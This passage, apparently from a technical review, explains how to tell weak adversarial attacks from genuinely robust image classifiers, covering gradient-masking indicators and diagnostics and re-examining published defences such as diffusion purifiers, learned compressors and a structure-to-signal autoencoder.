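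Kang and colleagues also prove an inequality that links a large gap between the distributions of $x_t$ and $x'_t$ to errors in the diffusion model. The upper bound on the gap contains a constant that grows with the square of the model's largest output. Once this constant exceeds 4, which seems likely for images with thousands of coordinates, the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative, because the gap can never exceed 1. A large gap also doesn't guarantee a wrong label, since the distortion may not affect the classifier's output, just as later layers can discard a hidden change. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a large $\lambda$ can draw the search away from the classifier's decision boundary, while a small one leaves the gradient problem in place.

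Accuracy under DiffAttack was highest for chains of moderate length. Very long chains add so much noise that the classifier makes mistakes even without an attack. Kang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of short chains to gradients that are easier to compute. If they are right, moderate chains appear more robust partly because DiffAttack has not overcome their gradient masking, and their true accuracy under attack is lower than the table shows.

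## How to tell a weak attack from a robust model

A model may stay accurate under attack because it is robust or because the attack searched poorly. To tell which, a tester can look for results that a working attack should not produce. Athalye and colleagues list five: a single-step attack beats an iterative one, an attack without gradients beats one with gradients, random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, allowing larger perturbations does not raise the success rate, or some images are still classified correctly when perturbation size is unlimited. They warn that the list may not cover every case of gradient masking.

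### Budgets, steps and restarts

A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one permits, so a working attack cannot get weaker as the budget grows. The cross-entropy attack failed this test on one of the ballot classifiers, where it did less damage at 32/255 than at 8/255. The test needs an iterative attack, because FGSM can overshoot with its single long step. *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders* (Folz, Palacio and colleagues, 2018) reports that FGSM left an undefended ResNet-50 with 6.90% accuracy at 4/255 and 10.37% at 16/255.

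With an unlimited budget, the attacker can replace the image with one of another class, so every classifier should fail. A similar test works for an autoencoder, which has no label. The attacker can use any other test image as the input, so the attack should change the reconstruction by at least the largest distance between the clean reconstruction and that of any other test image.

Passing the budget test is weak evidence that an attack's gradients are good, because a large budget contains many damaging perturbations and a search with poor gradients may still find one. Gupta and Ajanthan's binary networks passed the test, even though no step size brought their accuracy to zero and transferred adversarial images fooled them more often than direct attacks did.

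Running more steps can reveal that an attack is weak if it was still making progress, but not if it had nearly stalled. On the sigmoid plateau, extending a default Adam run from 1,000 to 10,000 steps would make no visible difference. Restarts help if a reasonable share of starting points lead to a damaging region. If only 1% do, there is still a 37% chance that 100 restarts all miss it.

### Attacks that avoid the model's gradients

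Transferred and gradient-free attacks do not depend on the suspect gradients, so if they do better than a direct attack, that is strong evidence of masking. Thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones, kept 80% accuracy under its developers' direct attack but only 67% on images made to attack another network. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA to reduce accuracy to 30%. The transferred images were enough to detect the masking, but the 13-point drop they caused was only about a quarter of the 50-point drop under BPDA.

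The failure of transfer or gradient-free attacks is much weaker evidence than their success. A transfer attack can fail because the two networks have different weak points, and a gradient-free search needs many queries in a space with thousands of dimensions. The leaderboard RobustBench flags a model if the gradient-free Square Attack beats the gradient attacks. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) cautions that this flag can miss flawed evaluations.

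### Signs in the attack's own run

Pintor and colleagues use six indicators to look for faults in the attack run. They check two of them on ten images before the attack starts. The first signals a fault if the input gradient has zero length or computing it returns an error. The second samples 100 points within an $L_2$ distance of 0.001 of each image and signals a fault if the loss differs from its clean value by at least 10% on average, which suggests that the gradient is mostly noise.

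Three more apply after the attack:

- The attack found an adversarial example along the way but returned a later point that is not adversarial.
- The last ten steps contributed at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss, so the attack had not converged.
- The perturbation fools the substitute model used to compute it but not the real target.

If the attack still fails, the tester runs it on ten images with no limit on the perturbation size. If that also fails, the sixth indicator is positive.

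Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most-used attack libraries returned the last point instead of the best one, a mistake that is easy to fix. When the model is randomized, though, keeping the best point can count a chance error as a success. In *Keep It Real* (2025), Räber, Aczel and colleagues attacked a diffusion purifier on 64 images. Average accuracy over steps 50 to 100 was 28.1%, but only 14.1% of the images were classified correctly at every step. Athalye and colleagues avoid this problem in two of their tests by counting a success only if the model misclassifies the image ten times out of ten.

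The zero-gradient indicator misses cases where only part of the gradient vanishes, as when the 32-bit softmax drops just the correct logit's term. It also misses gradients that vanish later in the run, as probably happened with one of the ballot classifiers.

The convergence indicator depends on the length of the run. On the sigmoid plateau, default Adam raises the loss by almost the same tiny amount at each step. The last ten steps of a 100-step run therefore contribute 10% of the total increase, which triggers the indicator. In a 10,000-step run they contribute only 0.1%, so the indicator is not triggered even though the attack has achieved almost nothing.

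Pintor and colleagues re-evaluated defences whose original tests were known to be flawed, on 100 images each. The table shows the percentage accuracy of four of these defences under the original attack, under APGD with two losses, and after fixes based on the indicators.

| Defence | Original | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | After fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
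| k-winners-take-all | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

Neither loss was reliable on all four. On deep neural rejection, the logits were often nearly tied, which made the denominator of the DLR loss extremely small. The original attack on "Turning a weakness into a strength" used the raw gradients for its steps, and these were tiny. Normalising them and doubling the number of steps to 100 reduced accuracy from 77% to 1%, so the gradient's direction had been useful.

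The unlimited-budget indicator also fired on six published robust classifiers, for between two and all ten of the images tested. Pintor and colleagues call these evaluations unreliable. An attack that fails with no limit on the perturbation has a flaw in its search, but the search may fail far from the image and still work well within 8/255. They also stress that a model is not proven robust when none of the six indicators fires.

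### Locating the loss inside the network

These checks can show that an attack is failing, but they rarely show which layer is responsible. Four further measurements can help identify it. A tester should take them both at the clean input and at the point where the attack stopped, and record the results for each image separately, because an average can hide a group of images with zero gradients.

**Gradient norm after each layer.** Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of layer $k$. The ratio

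$$t_k=\frac{\|J_k^\top g_k\|}{\|J_k\|\,\|g_k\|}$$

compares the length that remains after the layer with the most the layer could have passed. It lies between 0 and 1. A sudden drop to zero points to a step function or to saturated units. A low value in many layers in a row points to gradual loss. The ratio does not show whether the gradient still points in a useful direction.

Recomputing the gradient at the same point in 64-bit arithmetic shows whether rounding has changed it. Rounding matters if many coordinates change sign. Even if nothing changes, the gradient may still have underflowed, because very large logit gaps underflow in 64-bit arithmetic too. Higher precision also doesn't remove the effect of Adam's $\epsilon$, so testing for that requires a separate comparison with sign steps.

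Power iteration on the network's Jacobian $J$ gives its largest singular value $\sigma_1$ and the matching unit input direction $v$. If an attack with $L_2$ budget $c$ changes the output by much less than $c\sigma_1$, it may have missed even the strongest local direction. New runs should then start from the perturbations $cv$ and $-cv$.

This test can wrongly suggest success. In the plateau example with two inputs, the attack stopped at a distortion of 0.05, although 0.98 was possible. It still passes the test, because the largest singular value there (0.1) times the budget (0.5) is also 0.05. The test also relies on the same derivatives as the attack. Those derivatives can be checked by comparing $Jv$ with $(f(x+hv)-f(x))/h$, which needs only forward passes, for a few small values of $h$.

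**Overlap with suppressed directions.** The share of the error signal that a layer nearly erases is

$$s_k=\frac{1}{\|g_k\|^2}\sum_{\sigma_i<0.01\,\sigma_1}(u_i^\top g_k)^2,$$

where the $u_i$ are the layer's output directions and the cutoff of 0.01 is a matter of choice. In the earlier three-layer network, this share at layer 2 is 0 for the first error signal and 1 for the second. For the second signal with 1% of the first added, it is 0.9999, but the input gradient then mostly follows the remaining 0.0001. A share near 1 is therefore a warning about direction as well as size.

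A high overlap does not prove the attack is weak, because the layer may be suppressing a direction that really has little effect. To check, the tester can backpropagate the matching input direction $v_i$ to the network's input, take a full-budget step in both directions along the result, and compare the output change with the linear prediction. The actual change far exceeds the prediction on the one-input sigmoid plateau and matches it exactly in a linear network.

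### A diagnostic sequence

The table lists the checks for simple faults first. After each repair, the tester should repeat the sequence, because one fault can hide another. The attack on k-winners-take-all needed three repairs, and some indicators still fired afterwards.

| Finding | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier point did more damage than the returned one | The code returns the last point | Return the best point |
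| The error signal at the logits is zero | Saturated softmax | Use the logit margin |
| The error signal is nonzero, but the gradient becomes zero at one layer | Step function or saturated units | Substitute a smoother derivative for that layer |
| The gradient changes direction in 64-bit arithmetic | Rounding | Attack in 64-bit arithmetic |
| The gradient varies between repeated runs or nearby points | Randomness or a jagged loss | Average over many samples |
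| Sign steps do more damage than the current update | Step size depends on the gradient's scale | Keep the sign steps |
| The loss is still rising at the end | Too few steps | Run longer |
| Transferred or gradient-free attacks do more damage | Misleading gradient in some component | Replace components' derivatives one at a time |
| Full-budget steps along suppressed directions do more damage | Plateau or a stronger competing direction | Start new runs from those points |

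Even if none of these findings appears, the damage found is only a lower bound. The tester should report the worst result for each image across all attacks, as Athalye and colleagues recommend, rather than the average result of the best single attack.

### Compression as a defence

Räber and colleagues compressed and decompressed each image before a ResNet-50 classified it. They compared compressors trained only for accurate reconstruction with compressors also trained for realism, which fill in plausible detail. They conclude that realism makes the model harder to attack and that gradient masking does not explain this.

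The table shows ImageNet accuracy (%) at a budget of 4/255. The transferred attack uses the classifier's gradients and ignores the compressor. The attacks in the last two columns use BPDA on the compressor. The first substitutes the identity, and the second substitutes a U-Net trained to imitate the compressor. CRDR is a compressor with adjustable realism.

| Compressor | No attack | Transferred | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 400 steps | Identity | U-Net |
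|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73 | 48.76 | 78.84 | 78.92 | 10.94 | 0.98 |
| JPEG | 70.30 | 65.68 | 8.72 | 0.26 | 18.70 | 5.19 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02 | 44.92 | 16.30 | 7.68 | 39.36 | 28.96 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72 | 59.80 | 35.88 | 19.22 | 56.36 | 47.62 |

When Räber and colleagues raised the budget to 16/255 and ran PGD for 400 steps, accuracy fell to 1.3% or less for JPEG and both versions of CRDR, but was still 77.84% for Hyperprior. Accuracy was 76.58% when they replaced the gradient through Hyperprior with a random vector, so the real gradient was no more useful to the attack than noise. They attribute this to gradient masking, and their results support that explanation. Changing only the compressor's derivative reduced accuracy from 78.84% to 10.94%, so the problem is in the compressor's backward pass, not in the classifier or its softmax.

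How the compressor masks gradients is still unknown. Learned compressors usually round their latent representation, which makes a zero derivative plausible, but Räber and colleagues do not report how many gradients were zero. Measuring the gradient norm before and after each operation would distinguish a zero derivative from a noisy one. Learned compression does not always mask gradients, since ten-step PGD reduced accuracy to 11.83% with HiFiC, the realistic compressor they pair with Hyperprior.

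Direct PGD does much more damage to CRDR than transferred images or substituted derivatives do, so CRDR's gradients are clearly informative. The main fault is that the attack used too few steps. With high realism, accuracy at 4/255 was 36.10% after 10 steps, 20.84% after 100 and 19.22% after 400. The 34.50% in the headline comparison comes from a ten-step attack, so it overstates robustness by about 15 percentage points. High realism still had an advantage after 400 steps, when high-realism CRDR kept 31% of its clean accuracy and low-realism CRDR kept 17%.

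Räber and colleagues also suspect more masking at 16/255, where accuracy was 7.98% under the U-Net attack and 13.93% under direct PGD. But the U-Net attack ran for 100 steps and PGD for only ten. When PGD also ran for 100 steps, accuracy fell to 2.54%.

Some gradient masking may remain in CRDR. With either version, the loss varied about six times as much around an image as it did with the bare classifier. Räber and colleagues considered averaging gradients unnecessary because the compressors are deterministic, but k-winners-take-all is also deterministic, and averaging was one of the repairs to the attack that exposed its weakness. They also take the near-total failure at 16/255 as evidence that accuracy at smaller budgets is genuine, but the same inference failed for binary networks.

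Their test of repeated JPEG compression shows gradient masking more directly. With perturbations limited to 8/255, a defence with 50 rounds of compression kept 67.92% accuracy when the attack backpropagated through all 50, but 7.10% when it backpropagated through only one. A single-round defence kept 5.50%, so the other 49 rounds added almost no robustness. Perturbations computed through 25 rounds also barely affected the undefended classifier, lowering its accuracy from 80.64% to 78.94%. Only the attack's gradients can explain that failure, because the classifier had no defence to remove the perturbations.

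### The structure-to-signal autoencoder

Folz and colleagues designed a defence that alters gradients. They trained an autoencoder on about 100 million images, then fine-tuned its decoder with gradients from the classifier they wanted to protect. The reconstruction was meant to keep the information the classifier uses, while gradients passing back through the autoencoder would reflect edges and other structure instead of classes. With a ResNet-50, clean accuracy fell slightly, from 76.03% to 75.00%.

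They attacked the combined model with FGSM, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and the basic iterative method (BIM), which resembles PGD without a random start. They also computed perturbations on the bare ResNet-50 and passed them through the defence. The table gives accuracy (%) under ten-step BIM. (The paper's tables appear to list source and target networks in reverse, judging by its text.)

| Budget | Attack through the autoencoder | Transferred from the bare classifier |
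|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | 62.05 | 2.65 |
| 10/255 | 53.64 | 0.44 |
| 20/255 | 41.21 | 0.08 |
| 80/255 | 11.78 | 0.00 |

The second column is strong evidence of masking. Folz and colleagues' white-box attacker can already run this attack, which needs only the classifier's gradients, although they present it as a hypothetical scenario that simulates an attacker who has found a way around the defence. Accuracy under attack at 5/255 is therefore at most 2.65%.

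At the strongest setting of Carlini and Wagner's attack, the transferred version lowered accuracy to 8.50%. Its perturbations were still smaller than those of the direct version at the weakest setting, which left accuracy at 36.66%. The direct version seems stronger when both use the weakest setting, where the transferred version left accuracy at 53.83%, but the direct perturbations there were about ten times as large.

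The iterative attack was stronger than the single-step one, and accuracy fell steadily as the budget grew, so neither of these checks revealed the fault. No direct attack fooled the model completely. Folz and colleagues treat this as a strength, although at a large enough budget it would be a sign of masking. The largest BIM budget, 80/255, is too small to turn every image grey. At 160/255, accuracy fell to 1.09% for an autoencoder without the fine-tuning, but they report no result at that budget for the fine-tuned one. They also report no restarts, longer BIM runs, gradient-free attacks or zero-gradient counts.

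The success of transferred images suggests that the autoencoder's derivative is misleading. The remedy is to replace that derivative with the identity, because the autoencoder is trained to return roughly its own input. Folz and colleagues argue in an appendix that perturbations that fool the undefended classifier generally fool the defended one too. If so, the autoencoder removes almost none of the classifier's vulnerabilities and only makes them harder to find by backpropagation.

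They also propose adding random noise to the image before the autoencoder as protection. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20 brightness levels raised accuracy on the transferred 5/255 images from 2.65% to 50.48%. But they computed those images without the noise, so the test does not show how the model would perform against an attack that averages gradients over many noise samples.
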